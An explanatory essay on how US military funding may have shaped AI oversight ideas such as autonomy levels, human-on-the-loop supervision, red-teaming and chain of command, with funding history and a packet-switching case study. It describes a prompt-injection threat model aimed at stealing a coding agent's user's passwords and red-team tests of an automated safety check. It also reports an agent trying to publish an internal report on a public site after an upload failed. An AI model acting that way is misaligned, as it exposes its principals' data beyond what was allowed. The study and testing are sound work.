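# How military funding shaped ideas about controlling and overseeing AI

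## The military sponsors of AI research and the assumptions in question

From the 1960s through the 1990s, a single agency of the US Department of Defense supplied most of the money for artificial intelligence research in the United States, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing. Several of the ideas that companies and governments now use to keep AI under human control resemble military ones. Examples include sorting AI systems into levels of autonomy, putting a person "on the loop" to watch a system at work, and testing a system's safety by attacking it. The resemblance might be an imprint of military patronage. Patronage here means any payment for research by armed forces or defense agencies, whether or not the research has to do with weapons. An imprint is an effect of a sponsor's needs on researchers' assumptions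 that lasts after the money or the original purpose has gone.

The answer matters for AI control and oversight, meaning how people direct, watch, correct or stop an AI system. An assumption that served a sponsor's needs may not suit a chatbot or a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write and run software for a user). For example, US policy on autonomous weapons requires adequate training and set procedures for operators and commanders, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Chatbot users receive no such training. A method of supervision that works for trained operators could therefore fail for them, and a designer who adopted it without knowing its history might not think to check. Still, an idea's origin, military or civilian, does not determine whether it suits a coding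 agent.

### Who paid

Congress set up the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in August 1946. The agency's *Records Overview for Researchers* describes it as the first permanent US military agency devoted to funding civilian science in peacetime. The Air Force became involved in AI through the RAND Corporation, a think tank it had established shortly after the Second World War. Allen Newell, a mathematician at RAND, and Herbert Simon, a social scientist who consulted there, worked with the programmer J.C. Shaw on the Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first successful AI program.

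The largest sponsor was the Advanced Research Projects Agency, founded in 1958 and known at different times as ARPA and DARPA (the D stands for Defense). Its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) opened in 1962 and turned a handful of small AI projects into a large field, with early centers at MIT, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford. J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first director, believed AI was a key to improving command and control, the military practice of directing forces through a chain of command in which reports go up and orders come down.

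Civilian sponsors funded AI from the start. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the academics at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the summer meeting that launched the field, and Bell Laboratories and IBM supported some of the earliest work. Both companies cut back their programs when it became clear that fundamental research might not yield a product for more than a decade. Among civilian agencies, the National Science Foundation, NASA and the National Institutes of Health backed AI for scientific research, space exploration and health care. The National Research Council observes that NASA's and the health institutes' investments in computing, like the Defense Department's, ultimately rested on agency needs. Military sponsors were therefore not alone in funding research to serve a mission, and the civilian sponsors offer a comparison.

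In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) call the Defense Department "arguably the first major investor" in AI and still consider it a major one, even as companies grow more influential.

### Autonomy comes in levels

An autonomy level is a step on a scale that ranks systems by how much they do without a person. The scale depends on the assumptions that autonomy is a single quantity, that people can rank systems by it, and that a system's rank helps indicate how closely to watch it.

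Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels with one agent, whose model and tools stay the same, responding to the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms. When the user is a consultant, the agent writes the plan and asks for comments on it. The agent contacts an approver only when it hits an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs approval for a consequential step. An observer can read a log but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, which would make sense only if the scale itself is sound.

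*Agents of Chaos* (2026) instead uses a scale from L0 to L5, on which an agent reaches L3 only if it can recognize that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. The agents in that study sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but ranked at about L2 because they lacked that ability. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a designer's decision, separate from capability, so the same agents might rank much higher on their scale. The two are hard to separate in practice because most evaluations of agents' autonomy test capability, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) addresses this problem with two ratings, one for what an agent can do and one for what an organization allows it to do, and accepts that different organizations may want different numbers of levels.

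This suggests that designers impose the levels and that agents do not naturally fall into five or six kinds, but it does not refute the idea of levels.

### A person can supervise from on the loop

A human is in the loop when the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it asked the user before running a command or changing a file. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a programmer is on the loop when they let the agent run, read its output as it appears and stop it when something looks wrong.

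Engineers use a closely related term, supervisory control, for an arrangement in which a computer runs a process while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. For example, the operator of a chemical plant might enter a target temperature, let the computer adjust the valves and watch the gauges.

Weapons policy uses "in the loop" and "on the loop" a little differently from civilian AI. The Congressional Research Service describes a "human in the loop" weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, so a missile that guides itself to a chosen target can qualify. This is a looser standard than requiring a coding agent to get permission for every command. "On the loop" means the operator can monitor the weapon and halt its attack, which is closer to the civilian meaning.

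The assumption at issue is that a person supervising an autonomous system will notice trouble and step in soon enough to matter. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) has built this assumption into a standard for AI agents in government by naming the "human-on-the-loop model" as a suitable form of oversight. In this model, systems run autonomously and humans observe and intervene when needed.

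Programmers seem to move toward the same arrangement on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is plausible. But we can't tell from a count of interruptions whether people stepped in when it mattered. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Many of these interruptions steered the agent, and only some can have stopped a dangerous action.

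*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more direct test of human attention, though with the person in the loop, approving commands before they ran. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made that check, instead of the person's approval, the default for individual and team subscribers.

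The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had a product decision to defend. Still, someone who misses a danger with a question attached to it does not look like a good bet to spot one in a scrolling log. (It could go the other way. Watching without constant prompts may dull people less.)

### Safety means defending against an adversary

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. For a coding agent, the attacker might be a stranger who wants the user's passwords and can plant text on a web page the agent will read, but has no other access to the user's machine. A red team is a group assigned to act as the adversary to find weaknesses. Its members would write such pages and see whether the agent gives up the passwords. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions for anyone planning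 a red-team exercise, including which threat model the exercise probes.

In its strict form, the assumption is that a system is safe to the extent that it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail, so a failed attack is the best evidence of safety. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) partly adopts this assumption by treating AI red-teaming as a specialized branch of red-teaming for computer networks. Anthropic took a similar approach to testing its automated check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a failure rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

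The assumption of an adversary fits ordinary use less well. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, note that people may draw hateful or biased output from a model by accident as well as on purpose, and that red teams try to provoke such output first. A red team playing the enemy therefore also represents many users who mean no harm. The assumption fits accidents caused by the agent itself no better. Anthropic describes three incidents that its check stopped inside the company, none of which involved an attacker. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A list of possible attackers would leave out an agent that was trying to help but chose a bad workaround, unless the list counted the agent itself as an adversary, which is a large assumption of its own.

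### Authority runs down a chain of command

These assumptions may all rest on the idea that authority runs down a chain of command. On this view, an autonomy level measures how much authority a superior has delegated, the person on the loop is a superior who can overrule the system, and the adversary is an outsider trying to slip orders into the chain.

The AI company OpenAI uses the phrase "chain of command" in its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave. The Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because neither users nor developers can override the rule against it. A user who asks for a comic insult should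 generally get one, because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request. In the 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the general rule is that the model should obey users and developers except in specific categories of request that call for refusal or a safer answer.

The name alone is weak evidence of a military origin. OpenAI also compares the Spec to a written constitution, and hierarchy is common outside the military. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a military definition of control, as a commander's authority over subordinate organizations, alongside one from a management textbook, in which managers make sure the people they supervise carry out the intended strategy. OpenAI could have taken the idea from any large company, including its own.

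### Three claims that need different evidence

People often conflate three claims about military influence on AI: that the military paid for the research, that military needs shaped it, and that this influence persists in AI oversight today.

Budgets and contracts can show whether the military paid for research. They have largely settled this for American AI research as a whole, but total funding does not show who paid for any particular idea. For example, the Air Force's support for the Logic Theorist does not mean that it sponsored the idea of autonomy levels.

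To show that military needs shaped the work, one has to show that it would have gone differently under another sponsor. This is hard to do for the Logic Theorist. The Air Force paid for nearly all of it, yet the program proved theorems from Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, which is not an obvious military need. Newell later stressed that his work with Simon reflected the agenda of Carnegie Tech's business school. But according to the National Research Council, the school drew heavily on funding from the Ford Foundation, the ONR and the Air Force, so it is hard to separate its agenda from the sponsor's. Widder and colleagues add that military priorities steer researchers, but the technologies that laboratories promise also steer military priorities. A close match between a grant call and a researcher's interests therefore does not show which influenced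 the other.

The claim about persistence is the broadest, covering both commercial practice and AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Resemblance is weak evidence for it, because two groups with the same problem can reach the same answer independently or learn it from a third. Chin and colleagues, for example, trace both military and management ideas of control to cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves through communication and feedback. Documents or people connecting the groups would be better evidence. Feng and colleagues provide a starting point by basing their definition of autonomy on one from robotics, the ability to operate without a human operator for a long period. One would still have to find out where the roboticists got the definition, who was funding them, and whether working on robots for a civilian sponsor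 would have led them to a different one.

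## How historians say a sponsor shapes research

Historians of physics have argued since the 1980s about whether American research would have gone differently under another sponsor. Paul Forman (1987) started the dispute in *Behind Quantum Electronics* by tallying who had paid for the research. David Kaiser (2020), going through Forman's tally in a lecture at MIT, said that funding for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. Defense-related agencies provided 96% of the money in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in 1950. The defense share includes the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian agency that was responsible for nuclear weapons and also paid for most of the big particle accelerators.

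Forman argued that military funding changed what physicists worked on as well as how much work they did. His main case was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser, where he saw physicists turning toward techniques and devices that the armed forces could use. He concluded that physicists had lost control of their discipline while wrongly believing they still ran it.

Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, agreed that defense-related agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but held that physics flourished and diversified under them, with growth in particle physics as well as in fields directly relevant to national security, such as microelectronics. In the version published in 1990, he also objected to Forman's reasoning, arguing that anyone who says the military diverted physics has to presume a "true" course that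 physics would otherwise have taken, and nobody knows what that was.

The objection is a good one against Forman's description of military funding as "distorting", a word historians still dispute, according to an essay in Berfrois. It is weaker against the narrower claim that physicists with a different sponsor chose different problems, which can be examined without knowing the true course of physics. The United States had almost no such physicists, because 96% of the money came from defense-related agencies, so a comparison has to come from another country or another field.

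### Civilians who proposed military uses

Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, made a similar argument about computers in *The Closed World* (1996), but with more influence running in both directions. In passages read on *The Closed World* (2023), an episode of the podcast The Cache Flush, Edwards argues that practical military objectives sped computing up and guided it "down particular channels," but that more often than not, civilians pushed for applying computers to military problems. His example in the Computer History Museum talk *Paul Edwards* is SAGE, the computerized air-defense system. He traces it to academic scientists and engineers, whom military money and world events then spurred on.

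If that is right, a contract is no better than a grant call as evidence of who influenced whom, because the scientist may have talked the officer into it. (Widder and colleagues argue that grant calls can still "enlist" researchers.)

Edwards's "closed world" is a chaotic and dangerous space that people hope to make orderly with computers and rational planning. In *Eindämmung*, he connects it to "containment", the US policy from 1947 of holding back communism, which evoked the image of a container ringed by American military power. After Vietnam, General William Westmoreland described a future army built around an "integrated area control system" of sensors, communications and data processing. Edwards considers this a utopian vision that practical need cannot explain. On this account, officers and scientists came to share the view that computers were for centralized command and control. That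 claim is harder to check than a budget, because contracts don't record shared views.

### Four routes from a sponsor to a researcher

These histories suggest that a sponsor could affect research by choosing problems, supplying vocabulary, training people and setting the tests of success.

The most familiar way a sponsor shapes research is by influencing which problems researchers choose. Physics Today's *Cold War science* describes a 2015 article in which Benjamin Wilson traces nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light interacts with materials, to the prospect in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. A sponsor can have this effect without paying for any research. IBM developed its first production computer, the 701, at its own expense, but only after it had letters of intent from 18 Defense Department customers, as Edwards recounts in the passages on The Cache Flush.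 A historian who looked only at research grants would miss this influence. They could also overestimate the military's influence on the work it did fund, since half of the ONR's research and development money went to nonmilitary work, according to Physics Today.

Vocabulary can carry assumptions. An engineer who calls the person at the keyboard an "operator" may then assume that this person is trained and has a duty to watch the screen. The evidence for this is in glossaries and in the first documents to use a term, though people also borrow words without borrowing the ideas behind them.

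Sponsors also shape research through training, though more slowly. Kaiser shows that after the war, the number of physics doctorates grew twice as fast as the number for all fields combined. The share of Americans of graduate-school age was falling at the time, so Kaiser attributes the growth to deliberate policies and incentives. Researchers who train on a sponsor's problems take the methods and contacts to later jobs, even when someone else funds the work. Evidence of this influence would appear in their careers and in lists of doctoral students.

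A sponsor can also decide what counts as success. If an air force asks how much of a network would survive a bombing and a bank asks how fast replies come back, they will probably get different networks, even from the same engineer. This may be a sponsor's most important influence on AI oversight, where much depends on which tests a system has to pass.

### How an effect could outlast the money

Forman and Edwards mostly describe research that the military was still paying for. An influence is an imprint only if it lasts after the sponsor leaves, and organizational theory offers an explanation of how that could happen.

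Arthur Stinchcombe (1965), in *Social Structure and Organizations*, observed that organizations often keep features of the period in which their kind first appeared. He suggested that these features may still work well, that tradition and vested interests may protect them, or that the organization may face so little competition that it can survive with features that work badly. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik (2013), in *Imprinting*, extended the idea to industries, routines and individual careers. They define imprinting as a process in which something takes on features of its surroundings during a brief period of susceptibility and keeps them even after the surroundings have changed a great deal.

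For American AI research, the susceptible period might be the 1960s, when IPTO turned a few small projects into a field. Assumptions from those years could have lasted in textbooks, software and the habits of former students. But if an assumption has lasted because it still works, which is the first of Stinchcombe's reasons, its survival isn't evidence of the sponsor's influence. An assumption that people keep even though it no longer works would be better evidence.

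Communications engineers in the 1960s faced an imprint of this kind, though it came from the telephone, a civilian technology. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, complained that networks carried computer data over links and concepts meant for voice. Davies (1966), in *Proposal for a Digital Communication Network*, explained that new equipment has to work with all the existing equipment. A network can therefore keep for many years the shape that its earliest designers assumed.

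### The rival explanation

People who supervise fast machines may reach the same ideas regardless of who funds them. Suppose a coding agent issues thirty commands a minute and a person needs ten seconds to judge each one. The person can approve only six a minute. They can slow the agent down, let it act while they watch (which puts them "on the loop"), or hand the checking to another program. An air force and an insurance company would face the same options. If this explains why both put people on the loop, the military could have funded all the early research without shaping its ideas.

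Both explanations can be partly right. A common problem may make an idea likely to appear somewhere, while a sponsor affects when it appears, what people call it and which version they build.

### Contact, order and comparison

Three tests can help to tell an imprint from a coincidence.

The test of contact is whether documents link the military source to the later use. A citation, a shared author or the minutes of a meeting would count. Such a link does not prove influence, because people sometimes cite work they reject or work they found after finishing their own. Influence is also possible without a documented link, because people forget conversations and governments keep some documents secret.

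The test of order is whether the military version of an idea came first. If the civilian version is older, the military did not originate the idea, though it may have spread it. An older military version may have influenced the civilian one, but the order alone does not prove that it did. The result also depends on where the historian begins. *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors, Hackers*, an essay on histories of the internet, points out that a history starting with Baran roots the internet in the Cold War, while one starting with Robert Taylor, who ran IPTO in the late 1960s, presents it as an engineer's bright idea.

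In the test of comparison, historians check whether civilian researchers without military money reached the same idea. If they did, the money was not necessary, but it may still explain why a particular company or laboratory took up the idea, because the military-funded version may be the one that spread. If no civilian group reached the idea, that might be because none could afford the work. Civilian researchers are also rarely free of military influence, because they read papers and attend conferences that the military paid for.

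The evidence that military funding shaped an idea would therefore be strongest if the idea had an older military version, documents linked that version to the idea's present use, and civilian researchers had solved the same problem differently.

### The tests applied to packet switching

Packet switching, the internet's method of carrying data, is a good test of how a sponsor shapes research because two people invented it for different sponsors. A telephone call traditionally reserved a line from end to end. In packet switching, the network cuts a message into small blocks, labels each with its destination and passes the blocks from one switching computer to the next, so that many users can share the same lines.

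Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, named the US Air Force as the sponsor of his 1964 memorandum. He later recalled that RAND's simulations had shown that an attack on American nuclear forces would also knock out long-distance telephone service, because calls depended on too few switching centers. He set out to design a network that would let several hundred stations communicate after an enemy attack. He measured success by the percentage of stations that survived and could still reach the largest group of survivors. In simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, a network with three or four times the minimum number of links withstood very heavy damage.

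Baran also wanted to avoid any central control point, which an enemy could destroy. Each block carried a counter that went up by one whenever a switch forwarded the block. A switch could therefore work out routes from the counts on incoming blocks. If blocks from San Francisco arrived on one link with a count of 7 and on another with a count of 12, the switch would send traffic for San Francisco down the first link, and use the second if the first was busy or destroyed.

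Participants disagree about the network's exact military purpose. Baran (1965), in *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network*, connected the design to "flexible response", a doctrine under which commanders would need to send much more than a single launch order. Willis Ware, then a manager at RAND, said the aim was only to get that one order out (quoted in Bellovin (2005), *Nuclear survivability*). Baran's briefing is better evidence for the design as it stood in 1965 because it dates from that year.

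Donald Davies worked at the National Physical Laboratory, a British civilian institution, and came to the problem through time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once. According to History of Computer Communications' *Donald Davies*, he heard a lot about Project MAC, MIT's time-sharing work, at a 1965 conference in New York. He then hosted a seminar with MIT scientists on November 2 and 3 and wrote down his idea in a memo dated November 10.

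Davies was thinking of people conversing with a computer, who turn to something else if a reply takes more than about ten seconds. He expected most of the traffic to come from business, where a single purchase might involve computers belonging to a supplier, a transport firm and a bank. He therefore wanted network delays to exceed 100 milliseconds only very rarely, and charges to depend more on the amount of data sent than on the time taken. His packets held up to 128 eight-bit characters, or 1,024 bits, the size Baran had suggested.

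Baran presented parts of the concept to Air Force audiences in the summer of 1961, according to a passage of the memorandum quoted in flyingpenguin's *1964 Introduction to Distributed Communications Networks*. That was more than four years before Davies's memo. The earlier date and the matching block size together seem to make a strong case for military origin.

The evidence on Davies's contact with Baran's work weakens that case. Davies learned of it only after lecturing on his own ideas in March 1966. History of Computer Communications names the director of a computer-aided design center as the person who told him, while Living Internet identifies someone from the Ministry of Defence, but both place the conversation after the lecture. Davies cited Baran's memorandum in his June report and wrote that such highly connected networks "are not needed in a civil environment", though he credited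 Baran with showing the value of spare connections when equipment fails.

Davies may have come across Baran's work earlier and forgotten it. A contributor to the Computer History Wiki's *Talk:Packet switch* points out that a magazine with a circulation of about 160,000 printed an abstract of Baran's work in August 1964. Still, the week between the seminar and the memo explains well where Davies got the idea, and independent invention seems much more likely.

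The comparison suggests that nobody needed military money to think of packet switching. It also supports the rival explanation, because the two men had similar technology to work with. Both knew the telegraph practice of storing a message at a relay station and sending it on later, and both planned around lines carrying about 1.5 million bits per second, the rate of new digital telephone equipment. Davies's own laboratory was civilian, but the research that set him thinking had a military sponsor, because ARPA paid for Project MAC.

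The sponsors' purposes show more clearly in the details. Baran planned for three or four times the minimum number of links. Davies admitted that he had not thought carefully about redundancy and guessed that it would take no more than 30% extra equipment. Baran had every switch work out routes for itself, whereas Davies kept the switches simpler by having the computer at the point of entry write the route into each packet. Their purposes did overlap, since Baran also argued that sharing lines would save money. Military sponsorship influenced the heavy redundancy and the lack of a central point much more than the use of packets.

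Money then strongly affected which network got built. *Packet Switching*, a history of the British work, says Davies's laboratory could afford only a small network on its own site, while the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, showed polite interest. In 1967 Lawrence Roberts, who managed ARPA's plan to connect its research computers, learned of the British design at a symposium. He took the term "packet switching" from Davies, a civilian, and used some features of the design for the ARPANET, the precursor to the internet. ARPA recruited Baran the same year. The Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, which had four nodes by December 1969.

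## What the funding records show

The Defense Department supplied about 84% of federal money for AI research in both 1984 and 1988, the first and last years of the most detailed figures. For earlier years, the evidence comes from single grants, the budgets of larger computing programs and participants' recollections. Most later figures are less useful for measuring AI funding because they cover computer science as a whole, a university's entire research income or a budget request.

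### Small sums before ARPA

Even a small civilian grant could influence who took part in a workshop. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, mainly to cover the academics' summer salaries and expenses, while companies paid for their own researchers. The foundation's officials had doubts about the idea, according to the National Research Council. One of them, Robert Morison, pressed the organizers John McCarthy and Claude Shannon to invite a wider range of people, and they revised the proposal on his advice.

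The Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded early neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. The best known was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. The ONR and the Air Force also paid for most of the AI work by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their students at Carnegie Tech until the early 1960s.

Military support for AI at MIT was so informal that a search of grant records might miss it. In September 1957 John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, then assistant professors of mathematics, started an AI project after a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory. Wiesner gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return they agreed to supervise some of the laboratory's graduate students.

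IBM might have become a civilian alternative to military funding. It hired McCarthy for a time after the workshop, and he thought the company was likely to pursue AI vigorously. But an internal IBM report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for the field.

### ARPA and the university centers

ARPA's computing office, IPTO, had a budget of $9 million in 1962, $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970, according to the National Research Council. Within two years of the office's opening, ARPA was providing more money for computer science research than all other federal agencies combined. AI received only part of this money, which covered every kind of computing.

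The best-known estimate of AI's share comes from Project MAC, MIT's ARPA-funded program on time-sharing, which spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, or about $770,000. Each year, then, a program at one university spent about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant on AI. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020) gives the same numbers but cites the National Research Council, so it is not independent confirmation.

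Other figures in the Council's own history are hard to reconcile with this estimate. According to one chapter, Project MAC received a total of $25 million from 1963 to 1970, or more than $3 million a year, and MIT's AI laboratory received $1 million through the project. At $770,000 a year, the laboratory would have passed $1 million in its second year. The $1 million may cover a shorter period or only some of the AI work, and the $2.3 million may describe an early year. It seems safest to treat $770,000 as a rough guide to a typical year.

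ARPA concentrated its AI funding in a few places. It increased Stanford's allocation in 1965, and McCarthy's laboratory there used the money to improve its computers and start five large team projects. Newell later wrote that support on the scale Carnegie received "had not been in our wildest imaginings". The Stanford Research Institute, a separate organization, became a fourth center in 1966. Nine other universities, including Maryland, Rutgers and Texas, received less support.

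A sponsor that supports most of the leading laboratories can influence a whole field through a few decisions. This concentration also makes comparison difficult, as it did with the physicists Forman studied, because in 1968 the United States had almost no large AI laboratories without military money.

### Federal support by agency

Consistent federal figures for computer science begin in 1976. Between then and 1995, annual federal research funding in the field grew from $180 million to $960 million in constant 1995 dollars. The Defense Department provided about 60% of the money over the period, and the National Science Foundation about 20%, according to the National Research Council.

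The civilian share was larger in the kinds of research that universities do. The National Science Foundation provided about 40% of federal funding for computer science research at universities, and 40% to 45% of the funding for basic research in most years. A professor working on the theory of computation in 1980 therefore had a real alternative to military funding, even though the military dominated the total.

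The figures for AI show a similar split. The National Research Council reprints estimates for 1984 to 1988 that separate basic research from applied research, which aims at a particular use.

| Federal funding for AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic research, Defense Department | $32.1 million | $51 million |
| Basic research, other agencies | $12 million | $35 million |
| Applied research, Defense Department | $56.5 million | $178 million |
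| Applied research, other agencies | $5 million | $10 million |
| Defense share of basic research | 73% | 59% |
| Defense share of applied research | 92% | 95% |
| Defense share of all AI research | 84% | 84% |

The overall share hardly moved because civilian agencies nearly tripled their spending on basic AI research while the Defense Department more than tripled its spending on applied research, mostly through DARPA's Strategic Computing program. Any military influence that came through basic research should therefore have weakened during these years, while any that came through applications should have held steady or grown.

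The funding total is more reliable than its division into categories, because the line between the categories is not firm. DARPA budgeted Strategic Computing as an applied program, although its goals required fundamental advances. The Council warns that such classifications are somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence.

These percentages cover only federal money, and companies also paid for research. By the Council's rough estimate, federal funding made up a third of all spending on computing research in the late 1970s. The federal share fell to 15% in the early 1980s and was back at a third by 1992. No comparable estimate exists for AI alone, so "84% of federal funding" cannot be converted into a share of all American AI research.

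The Defense Department's share of federal support for academic computer science then fell below half, to 49% in about 1997, according to a National Science Foundation brief, though the department was still the field's largest federal sponsor. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included some basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. DARPA also funded AI under other headings, including a program on intelligent systems and software that received roughly $60 million in 1995.

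### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress tried to reduce the military's role in academic science. The Mansfield Amendment, named after Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield, was section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the act authorizing that year's military research and procurement. It barred spending the act's funds on any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

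Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* reported in February 1970 that Mansfield objected to the universities' dependence on the military. By his figures, the Defense Department planned to spend $311 million on academic research in fiscal year 1970, compared with $277 million from the National Science Foundation. He wanted the defense figure to fall to no more than a quarter of the foundation's by the end of the following fiscal year. At 1970 levels, that would have meant a cut to about $69 million. He hoped Congress would consider giving civilian agencies more money to make up the difference, but said a smaller total "would not be a national calamity".

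The Pentagon first replied that it already supported only relevant research and expected no new kind of review. After Mansfield protested, Deputy Secretary David Packard ordered project managers to write a statement for each new project, explaining its purpose and how it related to a military function. Managers had to end any project that failed the test.

The test left so much room for judgment that almost any AI project could probably pass it. Donald MacArthur, a Pentagon research official, told Physics Today that it was very difficult to connect a project to a specific military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps". For instance, a project on how computers represent knowledge might help a program understand written English, which might help it sort intelligence reports, which might help a commander plan an operation.

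Some projects were disqualified under section 203. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, refers to equipment from these projects in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research* (1970). According to another GAO report, the Air Force also reviewed every current project in its Office of Scientific Research.

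Military funding for the main AI centers seems to have continued. The National Research Council found that ARPA's funding for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much". In 1971 the agency committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand speech. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes an AI community that grew steadily through the 1970s.

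Other fields fared worse than AI. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, find that total Defense Department funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. AI may have escaped the worst of the cuts because the Pentagon could plausibly say that it needed computing. In a letter to Mansfield, the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, listed some areas of computer science among the department's unique needs.

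For AI, the type of work and the amount of paperwork changed more. IPTO at first classed all its computer research as basic, but by the early 1970s more than half of its budget was for "exploratory development", the Pentagon's category for applied research. Researchers had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009) gives the example of the Information Sciences Institute in California, which was founded in 1972 specifically to pursue applications and received much of its early support from DARPA.

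It is hard to know how much of this the amendment caused. The Vietnam War was straining research budgets, and Lawrence Roberts, who became IPTO's director in 1969, gave AI its own budget line, which invited closer scrutiny. In 1973 a skeptical British report by the mathematician James Lighthill prompted the Pentagon to review DARPA's AI program. George Heilmeier, who came from industry, ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977 and pressed for useful products. The amendment covered only one year's funds. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* reports that Congress later softened and then repealed its wording, but holds that the amendment still damaged the research environment at ARPA.

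The episode also makes grant files harder to use as evidence. Some program managers thought they could comply by rewriting their project descriptions, and the National Research Council has no doubt that they were often right. A 1970 paragraph linking a theorem-proving program to battlefield planning may therefore show only what a manager thought would satisfy the auditors. A 1965 file without such a paragraph is equally weak evidence that the sponsor had no military purpose, because nobody had yet required one.

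The cuts may even have spread military influence into civilian work at companies, if scientists who moved there kept their sponsors' assumptions. Gross and colleagues find that early-career scientists with defense funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and that many went to industry. But the finding covers all fields, not just AI, and does not show whether the scientists kept those assumptions.

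### Defense money beside company money

Some universities still depend heavily on the Defense Department for research funding. Carnegie Mellon gets 42% of its research funding from the department, and only two universities receive more defense money, according to Widder and colleagues. That figure covers the whole university, so the share in AI could be higher or lower. By default, Carnegie Mellon requires that researchers be free to publish military-funded work, but its semi-autonomous units may accept restricted projects.

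For 2024, the Defense Department asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI research, development, testing and evaluation. Most of that was probably not for basic or applied research, which together made up less than 10% of the department's research and development spending in 2022. Most of the rest went to prototypes and operational systems. If the AI request was divided the same way, which it may not have been, less than $180 million was for basic and applied research.

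The department has also become a customer of the leading AI companies. In June and July 2025 it awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop prototypes for national security uses, though actual payments could be much lower. These contracts came years after the companies had developed their main methods, so they cannot have been the original source of the ideas about oversight that the companies were already using. They could still affect what the companies build next. Pyati's *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense* describes a strategy the department began in January 2026 to make the military an "AI-first" force.

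Four technology companies planned as much as $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, about 400 times the Pentagon's 2024 request for AI. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

The ratio compares two different kinds of spending. Capital spending buys assets that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Much of this equipment will serve paying customers, and some of the money has nothing to do with AI. A research budget pays mainly for people, experiments and computer use. A data center can support research, but its price is not a measure of how much research is done there. A comparison with each company's spending on AI research, and ideally on oversight research, would be more useful, but company accounts rarely list these separately.

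The US government can look like a minor or a major sponsor of computing, depending on which spending is counted. In the early 1980s, it paid for about 20% of computing research and development, but about 40% of the research alone. The shares differ because most company spending went to development, which means turning known ideas into products.

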